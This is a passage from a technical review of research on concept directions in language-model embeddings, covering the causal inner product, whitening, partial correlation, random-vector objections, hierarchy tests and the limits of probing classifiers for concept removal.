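The four-word model generalises to any number of dimensions. Suppose that d concept directions form a basis and stand side by side as the columns of a matrix G. Every centred word vector is then a weighted sum of them, γ = Gc, where the list c contains the amount of each concept in the word. Let C be the covariance matrix of these amounts over the vocabulary. Then Σ = GCGᵀ, and

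GᵀΣ⁻¹G = Gᵀ(G⁻ᵀC⁻¹G⁻¹)G = C⁻¹.

The estimated inner products between the concept directions are the entries of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the amounts' covariance matrix C. If the amounts are uncorrelated, as Park and colleagues assume for separable concepts, C and its inverse are diagonal, so all the directions are orthogonal.

If some amounts are correlated, the entries of C⁻¹ correspond to partial correlations. The partial correlation between two amounts is the correlation between what remains of each after subtracting its best linear prediction from all the other amounts. The cosine between two concept directions under Σ⁻¹ is the partial correlation with its sign reversed:

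cos(γ̄_i, γ̄_j) = −(partial correlation of c_i and c_j given all the other amounts).

With only two concepts, there are no others to control for, so the partial correlation equals the ordinary correlation. That is why a correlation of 0.6 between gender and royalty gave a cosine of −0.6.

With three concepts, the cosine and the ordinary correlation can be completely different. Suppose a model has only the concepts good, kind and healthy, and the amounts of kind and healthy each correlate at 0.6 with the amount of good.

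| Correlation of kind and healthy | Partial correlation given good | Cosine between their directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.56 | 0.56 |

In the upper row, kind words tend to be healthy only because both kind and healthy words tend to be good. The directions for kind and healthy are orthogonal even though the amounts of kindness and healthiness are correlated. In the lower row, the amounts are uncorrelated, but among equally good words the kinder ones are less healthy, and the directions are far from orthogonal. So orthogonal directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for two amounts to be uncorrelated, even within the vocabulary, unless the two concepts are also uncorrelated with the other concepts.

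This does not contradict the covariance identity, because a word's projection is not always the amount of the concept in the word. The projections of a word form the list C⁻¹c. Each entry is the part of one amount that cannot be predicted from the others, rescaled. It equals the amount itself, up to scale, only if the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, as they were for the four words counted once.

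The inner product γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z depends only on the two directions and Σ, so one can compute it without naming the other concepts, and it is the same for any choice of the remaining d − 2 basis directions. In LLaMA-2 it therefore corresponds to a partial correlation given 4,094 other amounts, few of which have a known meaning. Marinov and colleagues read the non-zero entries of their matrix as "residual association" between concepts, which fits this interpretation. They and Park and colleagues plot absolute values, though, so their heatmaps don't show whether an association is positive or negative.

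The same reasoning applies to an objection to whitening. Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening their vectors lowered the average correlation between the model's projections and the human ratings by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlap between directions reflects meaning and that removing it distorts the concepts. But people who rate the kindness of a word presumably count whatever kindness shares with goodness, which a whitened projection leaves out, so we would expect a poorer match with ratings even if whitening worked perfectly. Keeping the shared part helps to predict how people rate a word, but it does harm when someone wants to change one concept alone.

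### Partial orthogonality

Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, apply the idea behind partial correlation to the vectors themselves. Two vectors are partially orthogonal given a set of other vectors if they are orthogonal after subtracting from each its projection onto the span of that set. Suppose "vegetable" is (1, 0, 0), "eggplant" is (1, 1, 0) and "tomato" is (1, 0, 1). The cosine between "eggplant" and "tomato" is 0.5. Subtracting their projections onto "vegetable" leaves the residuals (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal, so "vegetable" accounts for all of the similarity between the two vectors.

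Jiang and colleagues note that partial orthogonality becomes zero partial correlation when random variables replace the vectors. This connects their notion to the estimated causal inner product, because two concept directions are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹ exactly when the amounts of the two concepts are partially orthogonal given the amounts of all the others.

Jiang and colleagues also use an inverse matrix to construct vectors that reflect the dependence among a set of variables. They start from a graph that links two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. In the upper row of the table above, for instance, good would be linked to kind and to healthy, but kind and healthy would not be linked to each other. They then build a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and a number ε wherever there is a link, invert it, and pick vectors whose dot products are the entries of the inverse. With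 ε = −½, the vectors for kind and healthy have a cosine of 1/3, but they are orthogonal once their components along good are removed. Jiang and colleagues prove that almost any ε works. The exact construction needs as many dimensions as there are variables, which is impractical for a large vocabulary, so they also prove that a random projection to fewer dimensions approximately preserves the structure if each variable depends directly on only a few others.

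Their experiments used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and its vectors for 49,815 English words. They formed nine categories of ten words each and subtracted the part of each word's vector that lay along the vector for the category's name. This reduced the cosines between words in that category more than those between words in different categories. Subtracting "food" also made the vectors for beverages much less similar, perhaps because "food" can mean any nutrient.

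The experiments show that part of the overlap between related words is a shared component with a recognisable meaning. They do not test statistical independence, because "semantic independence", as Jiang and colleagues use it, need not be statistical. The experiments also use the ordinary dot product in CLIP's own coordinates, so the results do not apply to angles under Σ⁻¹.

### Two concepts in a single context

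Covariances over the vocabulary do not determine what a model predicts after a given text. An argument about those predictions has to use the softmax rule, and it needs no inner product.

Consider four words that cover every combination of two concepts W and Z, and write γ(w, z) for their vectors. For gender and royalty these are "man" (0, 0), "woman" (1, 0), "king" (0, 1) and "queen" (1, 1). If W has an exact concept direction, the two steps that change W are parallel, though possibly of different length:

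γ(1,1) − γ(0,1) = α₁γ̄_W and γ(1,0) − γ(0,0) = α₀γ̄_W.

Call the difference between these steps δ:

δ = γ(1,1) − γ(1,0) − γ(0,1) + γ(0,0) = (α₁ − α₀)γ̄_W.

Rearranging the same four vectors shows that δ is also the difference between the two steps that change Z. If Z also has an exact direction, δ is a multiple of γ̄_Z as well. The directions of separable concepts are not parallel, so only the zero vector is a multiple of both. Hence δ = 0, and the four words form a parallelogram.

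The odds ratio between W and Z in a context x depends only on δ, because the total in the softmax cancels:

log [P(1,1|x) P(0,0|x) / (P(1,0|x) P(0,1|x))] = λ(x)ᵀδ = 0.

An odds ratio of 1 means independence, so given that the next word is one of the four, its value of W is independent of its value of Z, whatever the context. In the toy model's text about the throne, for instance, "queen" and "man" have scores of 2.5 and −0.5, and "king" and "woman" have scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, so the odds ratio is 1.

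Any correlation between W and Z within such a quadruple must then come from differences between contexts. The covariance over a text is the average covariance within contexts, which is zero, plus the covariance across contexts between the probabilities of W = 1 and Z = 1. The text with four queens and four men could arise in this way, for example if half of its contexts have the context embedding (2.06, 0) and the other half (−2.06, 0).

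| | queen | king | woman | man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After (2.06, 0) | 79% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| After (−2.06, 0) | 1% | 10% | 10% | 79% |
| Average | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In each context the odds ratio is 1, so gender and royalty are independent. Averaging the distributions over the contexts gives a correlation of 0.6 between them. The model's concept directions are exact and orthogonal under Σ⁻¹, but the concepts are still strongly correlated in the text it produces.

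*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* contains a more extreme example with the verbs "walk" and "go". Verb and number (singular or plural) lie on perpendicular axes. In the hypothetical text, 30 per cent of the verbs are "walk", always plural, and 70 per cent are "go", always singular. The verb therefore fully determines the number, which amounts to 0.88 bits of information. A softmax model can come arbitrarily close to such a text while treating verb and number as independent in every context.

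The quadruple argument also limits what a model with exact directions can predict. For example, a model with an exact gender direction cannot produce the probabilities in the earlier French context, where "infirmière" was likelier than "infirmier" but "acteur" and "actrice" were equally likely. In such a model, if the two words in one gender pair are equally likely, then λ(x)ᵀγ̄_W = 0, so the words in every other gender pair must be equally likely too.

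A good predictor will sometimes need such probabilities. In the invented hospitals described earlier, gender and job are independent on the wards and in the operating theatres, but not when the two are combined. German has separate words for male and female nurses and doctors ("Pfleger", "Pflegerin", "Arzt", "Ärztin"), so the four words form a quadruple. When a German text mentions a hospital but has not yet revealed whether the scene is a ward or a theatre, the correct prediction is an average of the two cases, with an odds ratio of about 4.5 between gender and job. A model in which both concepts have exact directions must give an odds ratio of 1. To predict correctly, a model needs λ(x)ᵀδ to be about 1.5, the logarithm of 4.5, so the four words cannot form an exact parallelogram.

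Training for accurate prediction can therefore favor steps that are not exactly parallel. Dependence between concepts within a single context is reflected in δ, which we can compute directly from four word vectors, not in the angle between the two averaged concept directions.

### Uncorrelated but dependent projections

Zero correlation also leaves room for dependence within the vocabulary. Consider four words and two concepts, gender and past tense:

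| Word | Gender | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| actor | −1 | 0 |
| actress | 1 | 0 |
| walk | 0 | −1 |
| walked | 0 | 1 |

Each column averages to zero, and so does the product of the two columns, so the covariance is zero. The directions for gender and past tense are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹. The columns are still dependent, because a word with a gender never has a tense. The two concepts are also not causally separable in single English words, since no English word is both female and past tense in the way that "queen" is both female and royal. Concepts that rarely apply to the same word can thus have orthogonal directions, as can concepts that combine freely.

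Dependence of this kind occurs in real word vectors. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) applied independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose projections are as independent as possible, to 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. The projections S_i on these directions are uncorrelated by construction, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If two of them were independent, the average of S_i²S_j² would be 1. In the example with "actress" and "walked" it is 0, because one of the two factors is always zero. In the real vectors, the paper found that pairs of projections were dependent to varying degrees, even though the method searches for independent ones.

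This casts doubt on Park and colleagues' assumption as stated, but not on their theorem, whose proof requires only zero correlation. The theorem does not support treating orthogonality as a sign that two concepts are independent in the vocabulary. Zero correlation implies independence only in special cases, such as when the projections are jointly normal or when each takes only two values, as gender and royalty did in the four-word model.

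The table lists the inferences for two concepts W and Z, with Σ computed over the vocabulary and each word counted once.

| Given | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| γ̄_W and γ̄_Z are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹ | The word projections on W and Z are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. Adding Σ⁻¹γ̄_W to a context embedding leaves the log-odds of Z unchanged, if Z has an exact direction. | W and Z are independent in the vocabulary, uncorrelated in text, or causally separable. |
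| W and Z are causally separable | Their directions are orthogonal under any causal inner product. | Their directions are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹, which also requires uncorrelated word projections. |
| W and Z are correlated in text | Within a quadruple, either the contexts favour particular combinations or the four words do not form an exact parallelogram. | The directions of W and Z have a non-zero cosine under Σ⁻¹. |
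| W and Z both have exact directions, which are not parallel | Within a quadruple, W and Z are independent in every single context. | W and Z are independent over many contexts taken together. |

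## What the measured inner products show

Park and colleagues first tested whether the estimated inner product makes separable concepts orthogonal in LLaMA-2. They scaled their 27 concept directions, each estimated from 4 to 63 word pairs, to length 1. They then computed γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z for all 351 pairs of concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap.

Most entries were close to zero. The larger ones formed blocks along the diagonal because Park and colleagues listed similar concepts next to each other, with the verb concepts at the start and the language contrasts at the end.

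Capitalisation (lower⇒upper) also had noticeable inner products with every language contrast except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own. Their sample pairs fit this explanation, since "April" and "avril", "ami" and "Freund", and "Arbeit" and "trabajo" all differ in capitalisation as well as language. Suppose that half of the pairs in a list also change capitalisation, always in the same direction, and that the steps for language and capitalisation are orthogonal and equally long. The average difference is then a full language step plus half a capitalisation step, and its cosine with capitalisation is 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45. A value of this size would reflect impure word pairs and would not show that the model mixes the two concepts.

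### The plain dot product in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Most of the separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under the plain dot product, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal inner product still did better. Frequent⇒infrequent (as in "bad" and "terrible") had a high dot product with many separable concepts, and the causal inner product made these values much smaller. English⇒French had a low dot product with the other language contrasts, but a high causal inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French.

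In Google's Gemma-2B, the plain dot product showed no meaningful pattern, while the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest this is because Gemma uses the same vectors to read words and to predict them, which could make the origin of the space meaningful. A shift of the origin cannot fully explain the result, because it cancels out when one word's vector is subtracted from another's.

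Unequal variances could also explain, without any appeal to concepts, why values shrink when one switches from the dot product to the causal inner product. For random vectors with covariance matrix Σ, the typical size of the ordinary cosine is about √(tr Σ²)/tr Σ, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is 0.02 if the variance is equal in all 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, but 0.16 if ten directions carry half of the variance and the others share the rest equally. Whitening makes the variances equal, so it would also shrink the cosines in a vocabulary of random vectors. The small values are therefore weak evidence for the causal theory. The larger values for contrasts that share French are harder to explain this way, because lowering the chance level cannot make a cosine grow.

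### Contrasts that share a value

Write e, f and g for the points that represent English, French and German in the whitened space. The step from English to French is f − e and the step from French to German is g − f. Together they make up the step from English to German:

(f − e) + (g − f) = g − e.

If the three languages are symmetric, all three steps have the same length s. Taking the squared length of both sides gives s² + s² + 2(f − e)ᵀ(g − f) = s², so the inner product is −s²/2 and the cosine is −½. If the two contrasts both start or both end at the shared language, the cosine is +½. With a fourth language at the same distance from the others, the four contrasts that Park and colleagues used should have these cosines:

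| | English⇒French | French⇒German | French⇒Spanish | German⇒Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English⇒French | 1 | −½ | −½ | 0 |
| French⇒German | −½ | 1 | ½ | −½ |
| French⇒Spanish | −½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| German⇒Spanish | 0 | −½ | ½ | 1 |

The heatmap shows this pattern, with English⇒French far from orthogonal to the two other French contrasts and nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish. The same reasoning applies to the verbs. Six of the ten verb concepts are changes from one form to another among four forms, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". Of the 15 pairs of these concepts, 12 share a form and should have a cosine of ±½.

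The zero in the corner of the table, between English⇒French and German⇒Spanish, follows from the symmetry of the four languages. No word is both French and German, so the two concepts cannot combine freely. They are therefore orthogonal without being causally separable.

A cosine of magnitude ½ also does not show that the model has a general representation of French, because random word vectors can produce it. If two lists of equal length use the same French words, one paired with English words and the other with German words, the random French vectors appear in both average differences with opposite signs, and the cosine between the averages is about −½. If the lists share only half of their French words, it is about −¼. If the two directions were estimated from lists with no words in common, random vectors would give a cosine of about 0, whereas a model with a shared component for French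 would still give a clearly negative one.

### Concepts made of random words

The main objection to these measurements arose from a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". The paper estimates a category's concept vector from the words that belong to the category. The theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that the vectors for mammals, birds, fish and so on are the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a triangle. The paper tests these predictions on Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

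Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on Gemma with material that should not have given these results. They used

- categories of emotions, such as joy and sadness,
- five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects,
- the original animal categories, but with a random, untrained matrix in place of the model's word vectors.

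They found much the same orthogonality and polytopes each time.

The emotions are the weakest of these controls. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions because their meanings are opposite. But even if the vectors for joy and sadness are orthogonal, their difference is still a step from one to the other, just as the three corners of a triangle can represent three mutually exclusive languages. The nonsense categories and the untrained matrix are much stronger evidence, because neither contains any relation between concepts that a geometry could reflect.

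Golechha and colleagues also explain why this happens, starting with a vocabulary that has no more words than the space has dimensions. Put the k word vectors into a matrix X, one per row, and assume that none is a weighted sum of the others. Without centring, the dot products between the whitened words are, up to a constant factor, the entries of

X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ,

where ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which acts as an inverse on the directions that the words span. This matrix is a projection onto a k-dimensional space inside a k-dimensional space, so it is the identity. Every word is orthogonal to every other word. With centring, any two words have the same slightly negative dot product, and the difference between any two words is still exactly orthogonal to the difference between any two others. One can then sort the words into any categories at all, and the predicted right angles will hold for the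 average vectors of those categories.

The same calculation shows that if the word vectors were random, the step from "king" to "queen" would be orthogonal to the step from "man" to "woman", so gender would have no direction. In LLaMA-2, however, the held-out word pairs aligned with the average of the other pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts, which random vectors cannot produce. The objection therefore weakens the evidence that right angles between concept directions mean anything, but not the evidence that concepts have directions.

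Real models have more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the words orthogonal, and the argument then relies on random directions in high-dimensional spaces being nearly orthogonal. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the mean absolute cosine between random directions is √(2/(π × 4096)), or about 0.012, and the largest of 351 such cosines would typically be around 0.05. A heatmap entry of 0.01 for gender and language is what one would expect if the directions had nothing to do with either concept.

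Training does not remove this problem. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* reports simulations in which a trained model with enough dimensions tended to learn nearly orthogonal directions whether or not the concepts depended on each other. The proposed explanation is that vectors for the same concept in the two spaces need a large inner product, which tends to make them long, while the training distribution often requires a small inner product between vectors for different concepts. Long vectors with small inner products are nearly orthogonal.

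Small samples of word pairs push the cosines further towards zero. Suppose that in the difference for a single word pair, the noise has nine times the squared length of the concept's own direction. Averaging over m pairs divides the noise's squared length by m, so the concept accounts for a share 1/(1 + 9/m) of the squared length of the average, or 31 per cent for 4 pairs, 55 per cent for 11 and 88 per cent for 63. If the noise in two directions is unrelated, their measured cosine equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their shares. With 11 pairs for each concept, a true cosine of 0.4 would be measured as 0.22. With 4 pairs for one and 11 for the other, it would be measured as 0.16. The male⇒female direction in LLaMA-2 is an average over 11 pairs, so the true cosine could be moderate even where the entry in its row is small.

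### Does the hierarchy test answer the objection?

The work on hierarchies added a more specific test. It checks whether cos(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, ℓ_animal) is close to zero, where ℓ is the vector of a category, and compares the result with what one gets after replacing the parent category by something random. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If r is a random vector, ℓ_mammalᵀr is about zero in a high-dimensional space, so

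(ℓ_mammal − r)ᵀr ≈ −rᵀr,

which is negative for any r other than zero. The random parent fails the test because a vector is never orthogonal to itself.

The true parent has an advantage that does not depend on the model. Suppose that each category vector is the average of the category's word vectors. The vector for "animal" is then a weighted average of the vectors for mammals, birds, fish and the rest. If we average the product ℓ_animalᵀ(ℓ_child − ℓ_animal) over these subcategories with the same weights, we get ℓ_animalᵀ(ℓ_animal − ℓ_animal) = 0, whatever the vectors are. The cosines must therefore centre on zero even if the hierarchy is meaningless.

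Take 120 animal words, 30 of them mammals, and give every word an independent random vector. The expected cosine then depends on which words go into the two averages:

| Words used for the two averages | True parent | Random parent |
|---|---|---|
| All the words of each category | 0 | −0.45 |
| A separate random 70 per cent of each category | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| Lists with no words in common, four times as long for animals | −0.45 | −0.45 |

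Park, Choe and colleagues draw a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category, which reduces the built-in advantage but does not remove it. Their estimate is also more elaborate than a plain average, so the numbers in the table are only a guide. The last row is the useful test, because a model in which animal words share a component would give a value much closer to zero there. Testing more than 900 WordNet concepts does not remove the advantage either, because it applies to each of them. The follow-up therefore does not resolve the objection on orthogonality.

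### Geometry from word co-occurrence

A vocabulary can also have a structure that is neither random nor causal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the geometry of categories from how often words appear near each other. They start from the statistic

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur within the same window of text. M_ij is 0 if the two words meet as often as chance predicts and 1 if they meet three times as often. The word vectors of word2vec, an older and simpler method than a language model, can be constructed from this table. The dot product of two vectors is then approximately the corresponding entry of M.

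They assumed that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more. For a small family tree of organisms, they fitted M = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d), where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree. M is 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", which are one step apart, 0.17 for "bird" and "fish" (two steps), and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree" (four steps).

Nava and Wyart prove that, in a regular tree with a positive, decreasing function of this kind, the main directions of variation separate the categories from coarse to fine. The strongest direction has the same sign for all the words. In the organism tree, the next one separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The derivation does not involve causal separability or next-word prediction.

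Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on binary trees of 15 words taken from WordNet, sampling up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. Their score measures how closely the space spanned by the k strongest directions in the real vectors matches the space spanned by the k predicted directions. It is 1 for a perfect match and about k/15 for unrelated directions. Both word2vec vectors and the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B scored well above a baseline with the words shuffled. The result for Gemma was similar without whitening.

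Shuffling the words avoids the weakness of the parent test. It keeps the same vectors and number of dimensions and destroys only the match between vectors and meanings, so high dimension cannot explain the difference. Word vectors in a language model do carry a hierarchical structure. Nava and Wyart also repeated the parent test and found values near zero both in Gemma and in vectors built from their formula alone, but this evidence relies on a shuffled-parent baseline and has the same weakness as the original parent test.

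They conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The evidence supports a weaker claim, that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce this geometry. They acknowledge that their theory covers word2vec and not language model training, and they left out words with several meanings. A model trained to predict text could also learn similar vectors in another way.

The two explanations can both be true, because one concerns where the geometry comes from and the other concerns what one can do with it. They could make different predictions for separable concepts that are strongly correlated in text. Gender and the choice between "actor" and "waiter" would be such a case if text mentions men and women in different proportions in the two jobs. The causal theory, with its assumption about the vocabulary, predicts a right angle between the two concept vectors, whereas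 vectors that follow co-occurrence could form a smaller angle. The 27 concepts do not include such a pair.

### Twenty-eight pairs of languages

Marinov and colleagues measured inner products between concepts known to be related to different degrees. They used the 28 pairwise contrasts among four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They added three non-linguistic concepts and computed a heatmap of all 31 concepts for Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

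Of the 378 pairs of language contrasts, 168 share a language, so by the calculation above their cosines should be about ±½. Most of the other 210 had cosines close to zero. The remaining deviations followed known relationships between languages.

The reason becomes clear from an identity that holds for any four points:

(f − e)ᵀ(s − g) = ½(|e − s|² + |f − g|² − |e − g|² − |f − s|²).

Let e, f, g and s be English, French, German and Spanish. If all the distances are equal, the right-hand side is zero. If instead the squared distance is 1 between languages of different families and 0.8 within a family, the right-hand side is ½(1 + 1 − 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.2. The cosine is also 0.2, since both steps have length 1. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish overlap because both lead from a Germanic language to a Romance one. A cosine of 0.2 is about thirteen times the average chance value of 0.016 in the 2,560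 dimensions of Qwen3-4B, and such overlaps would be evidence of learned structure.

This structure reflects similarity between languages, but it is unclear whether it has a causal meaning. Word lists from related languages overlap in spelling. "Casa", for instance, means "house" in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, so the three languages share one token and one vector for it. Identical or similar tokens bring the points for related languages closer together, even if the model has learned nothing about language families. Marinov and colleagues also found larger values for poorly represented languages, where the estimates may be worse. They judged the match with linguistic relationships by looking at the heatmaps and did not test it statistically against a measure of linguistic distance.

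The four languages of a family also form a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the direction of the family as a whole. The tetrahedron is unremarkable, because any four points in a high-dimensional space form one unless they lie in a plane. The right angle is a version of the parent test. The tetrahedron's irregular shape is informative, because more similar languages are closer together, although shared spelling could contribute to that too.

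Marinov and colleagues also took inner products between concept directions and the context embeddings of Wikipedia passages. Any contrast that involved French or Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones. Male⇒female and German⇒English did not, but Italian⇒Portuguese did to some extent, although no passage was in either language. This test is independent of the heatmap because it uses vectors the model computes from running text. A direction estimated for one pair of languages thus carries some information about another pair, as one would expect if the steps between Romance languages had something in common.

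### Whitened Causal Alignment

If the causal inner product captures something real about concepts, whitening should help in tasks that depend on their geometry. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this on the transfer of concept directions between languages. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto another's. Whitened Causal Alignment whitens both sets of vectors before finding the rotation, then undoes the whitening for the target language. Acharya and colleagues measured the quality of a transfer as the cosine between the transferred direction and the one they estimated directly in the target language.

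The covariance matrix describes the directions in which the word vectors vary and how much they vary along each. The control keeps the amounts of variation but replaces the directions with random ones, using five random versions for each of the 68 combinations of 17 models and four language pairs. Across these combinations, the real method beat plain alignment in 50.3 per cent of cases, with an average gain in cosine of 0.0009. The randomised version beat it in 51.0 per cent, with an average gain of 0.0010. The difference between the two methods was not significant (p = 0.95).

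Whitening does better half of the time, which counts against its usefulness for this task. Acharya and colleagues interpret this as a sign that any benefit of whitening comes from damping the directions of high variance, whatever their meaning. But the result shows no benefit to explain, so it is little evidence about why whitening would work where it does.

It also provides limited evidence about whether separable concepts are at right angles, because the experiment did not measure those angles. Acharya and colleagues did not centre the word vectors, used a separate matrix for each language, and added 0.1 to the variance in every direction for stability. If most of the variances are well below 0.1, this addition makes them nearly equal, and whitening then has almost no effect, whether the directions are real or random.

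In the same work, Acharya and colleagues also tested whether concept directions lie mostly along the high-variance or low-variance directions of the word vectors, which bears more directly on the random-concept objection. Their index is positive when a direction lies mostly along the high-variance directions and negative when it lies mostly along the low-variance ones. In four models, the differences between 1,000 random pairs of tokens averaged about −0.10, and directions from counterfactual word pairs averaged about +0.07 (p < 0.0001 in each model). Concept directions in trained vocabularies therefore differ from random ones in a way that comparing angles after whitening does not reveal. Whitening may obscure this difference, since it shrinks the high-variance directions where the concepts are concentrated and gives more weight to the noise in the others.

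The opposite held for concept directions estimated from final-layer activations, which the models compute from text. The index was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.28. This fits the formula that converts concept directions to steering directions, λ̄_W = Σ⁻¹γ̄_W, although Acharya and colleagues do not explain it this way. The formula divides the component along each direction by the variance in that direction. For example, a concept direction with equal components along directions of variance 100 and 1 becomes a steering direction with components 0.01 and 1, almost entirely along the low-variance direction. The causal theory thus predicts at least the sign of the difference between the two spaces. Measuring the angle between the activation directions and Σ⁻¹γ̄_W would be a stricter test that random word vectors could not pass by chance.

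## Why one concept can predict another without being entangled with it

Researchers also judge whether a model keeps two concepts apart by what a classifier can predict from its vectors. Suppose someone removes the gender direction from a model's vectors, and a classifier trained on the rest still guesses gender well. Or suppose that the occupation direction alone is enough to guess gender. Both are cases of residual predictiveness, which is the ability to predict a concept from what is left after its own direction is gone, or from another concept's direction. It is tempting to conclude that the model entangles gender and occupation. Spelled out, the argument runs:

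1. A classifier predicts gender better than chance from the remaining part of the vector.
2. The remaining part therefore carries information about gender.
3. If a part of the vector carries information about gender, the model represents gender there.
4. If the model represents gender in the same part as occupation, changing one changes the other.

The occupation part of a vector can predict gender simply because the texts mention more women in some jobs than in others. The prediction shows that this part carries information about gender, but not that it represents gender. Information is a relation between vectors and labels over some population of contexts, whereas entanglement depends on what changes when someone moves the vector in a fixed context.

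### A case with exact directions

Take an invented model with four words, "waitress" (1, 1), "waiter" (−1, 1), "actress" (1, −1) and "actor" (−1, −1). The word vectors have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the ordinary dot product equals the estimated causal inner product. The directions of gender, (1, 0), and occupation, (0, 1), are exactly orthogonal. The model reads four kinds of text, and g and o are the two coordinates of the context embedding:

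| Context about a | Probability | g | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| female waiter | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| male actor | 0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| female actor | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| male waiter | 0.1 | −1 | 1 |

Adding a multiple of (1, 0) to any of these embeddings changes the odds between "waitress" and "waiter" but not the odds between "waiter" and "actor", so gender and occupation are not entangled.

The occupation coordinate o still predicts gender. The rule "guess a woman if o is positive" is right for the female waiters and the male actors, which make up 80 per cent of the contexts. Setting the gender coordinate g to zero everywhere does not change o, so the rule is still 80 per cent accurate even when the gender direction has been removed perfectly.

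On a balanced set, where each kind of context makes up a quarter of the total, the same rule is right half the time, which is chance. On a set with the probabilities reversed, it is right 20 per cent of the time. The model and its vectors are the same in all three cases.

### Four explanations for residual predictiveness

Correlation between the concepts is only one possible explanation. The researcher may have estimated the gender direction badly and so failed to remove all of it. Gender may occupy several dimensions, and the researcher removed only one. Or the model may use a single coordinate for both concepts, in which case they are entangled. The table shows the best accuracy a single cut-off can reach in each case.

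| Explanation | What the classifier sees | Correlated contexts | Balanced contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated concepts | o | 80% | 50% |
| Badly estimated direction | o − 0.6g | 80% | 75% |
| Several dimensions | a second copy of g | 100% | 100% |
| Real overlap | g + o | 90% | 75% |

On the correlated contexts, a perfect removal and a bad one both give 80 per cent. A balanced set distinguishes them, but it does not distinguish a badly estimated direction from real overlap, since both give 75 per cent. It also balances only the concepts that someone has labelled. In a set of biographies with equal numbers of male and female nurses, the men and women could still differ in the kind of ward they work on or the length of their careers, and a classifier could use those differences.

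The 0.6 in the table comes from estimating the direction by comparing group averages, a common method. Four out of five women in the invented texts are waiters, so the women's average embedding is (1, 0.6) and the men's is (−1, −0.6). The direction from the men's average to the women's is (1, 0.6), which has an occupation component. Removing it leaves o − 0.6g, which still contains gender.

A probe fitted to text also picks up correlated concepts, even when they don't improve its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Suppose the training texts have the gender and occupation coordinates (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5), (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). Gender alone separates the women from the men perfectly,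 with a margin of 1. Tilting the probe to (1, 0.5) widens the margin to 1.12, because occupation agrees with gender in the two examples nearest the boundary, so the fitted probe has an occupation component. Clean counterfactual pairs avoid this. In the invented model, "waitress" minus "waiter" and "actress" minus "actor" both equal (2, 0), however often each word occurs.

Correlated data can also make the directions of two concepts look alike. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers and called two concepts entangled if their fitted directions were similar. Their examples include "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in photographs of men. Their baseline method, which amounts to comparing group averages, would give (1, 0.6) for gender and (0.6, 1) for occupation in the invented model. These two directions have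 a cosine of 0.88, although the model's own directions are at right angles.

Erogullari and colleagues then added a penalty for directions that were not orthogonal. The directions became almost orthogonal and could still largely tell images with a concept from images without it. Prediction therefore did not need the overlap, which suggests that the overlap came from bad estimation and was not real. This evidence is limited because a high-dimensional space has many directions that predict almost equally well. In a controlled test, 70 per cent of the artificial birds with a given beak had a particular tail, but the classifiers were trained on the same birds, so the correlation could have shaped the classifiers as well as the estimated directions.

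### Debiasing word embeddings

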